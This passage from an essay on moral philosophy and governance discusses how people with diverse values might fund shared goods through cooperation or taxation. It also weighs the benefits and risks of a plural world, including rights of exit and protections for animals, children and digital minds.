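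They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Everyone values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. If they act separately, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to create civilisations, the outcome is a thousand times better by each person's own standards, because there are a million galaxies each worth a thousandth as much to them.

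In a second example, the world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people, who also need ordinary goods such as food and shelter. Each person values a dollar spent on their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who decides | Ordinary goods | Own simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | almost all | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
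| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The people in the last row fund the shared good because each dollar they contribute brings in $10 billion from everyone together. They are no more generous than the people in the other two rows.

Each person would prefer everyone else to pay for the good. They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but a single refusal would block it. If each of a million people had a one-in-10,000 chance of refusing, through error or stubbornness, there would be practically no chance of unanimity. If the contract needed only 90% of them, each could refuse and hope that enough others would sign. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also worry that people might alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. They therefore think the best approach at present is a government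 that taxes everyone for goods the voters choose.

They also discuss a more speculative solution called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains many minds that reason as we do, our choosing the shared good is evidence that they will choose it too, so nobody could expect to benefit from the others' contributions while withholding their own. This gives us a reason to act only if a disputed theory of rational choice is right and such minds' decisions match ours closely enough.

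The result depends on what people want. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor point out that people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If that continues, cooperation will not increase their giving. People also have nothing to trade if their values converge completely, and no shared good to fund if their values have nothing in common.

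The shared good need not be the best one, either. A nationalist who values her country's glory a hundred times as much as the general good would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots on the former than with 10 billion people worldwide on the latter. A large group might also agree on something terrible, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, and taxation would then force objectors to help pay for it.

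### Who gains from pluralism

People gain most from pluralism if their ideal needs few resources and little control over others. Examples include a religious community that wants its own valley and someone whose moral duties concern only her own conduct. A small minority with vast ambitions can also gain if nobody else wants the same galaxies. A majority loses if it could otherwise have imposed its ideal everywhere, unless the minority offers it something in return.

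Pluralism also has a drawback for anyone who condemns what other people do among themselves. If any given society has a 5% chance of permitting some terrible cruelty, a hundred independent societies will almost certainly include at least one that does, while a single worldwide society has a 95% chance of avoiding it. But if the single society permits the cruelty, it will be everywhere. The expected amount of cruelty is the same in both cases, so this gives someone who cares about the total no reason to prefer uniformity. Someone who also wants to avoid the worst case should prefer the hundred societies. Only someone whose main concern is that no society permits the cruelty would choose the single one.

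That calculation assumes that nobody can learn from the other societies or leave a cruel one. If people can do both, diversity should reduce the total, so a right to leave is among the most valuable institutions a plural world could have. Minorities also need protection from majority rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values greatly. Deals need courts or some other way to enforce them, and shared goods need taxes to fund them.

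These requirements are in tension because an authority strong enough to meet them could itself lock values in, as Hanson worries. Rawls agreed with Kant that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or constantly troubled by civil wars, and he preferred a confederation. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor would accept a few governments instead of one, but each additional government makes it harder to fund goods that the whole world values.

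A right to leave also does not help those who cannot use it, such as animals, small children and digital minds that somebody else owns. They cannot bargain either, so they need rules that no local vote or private deal can override, and those rules must rest on some view about who counts morally. The Thirteenth Amendment is such a rule. It took the decision about slavery away from the states, so it was intolerant by Douglas's standard.
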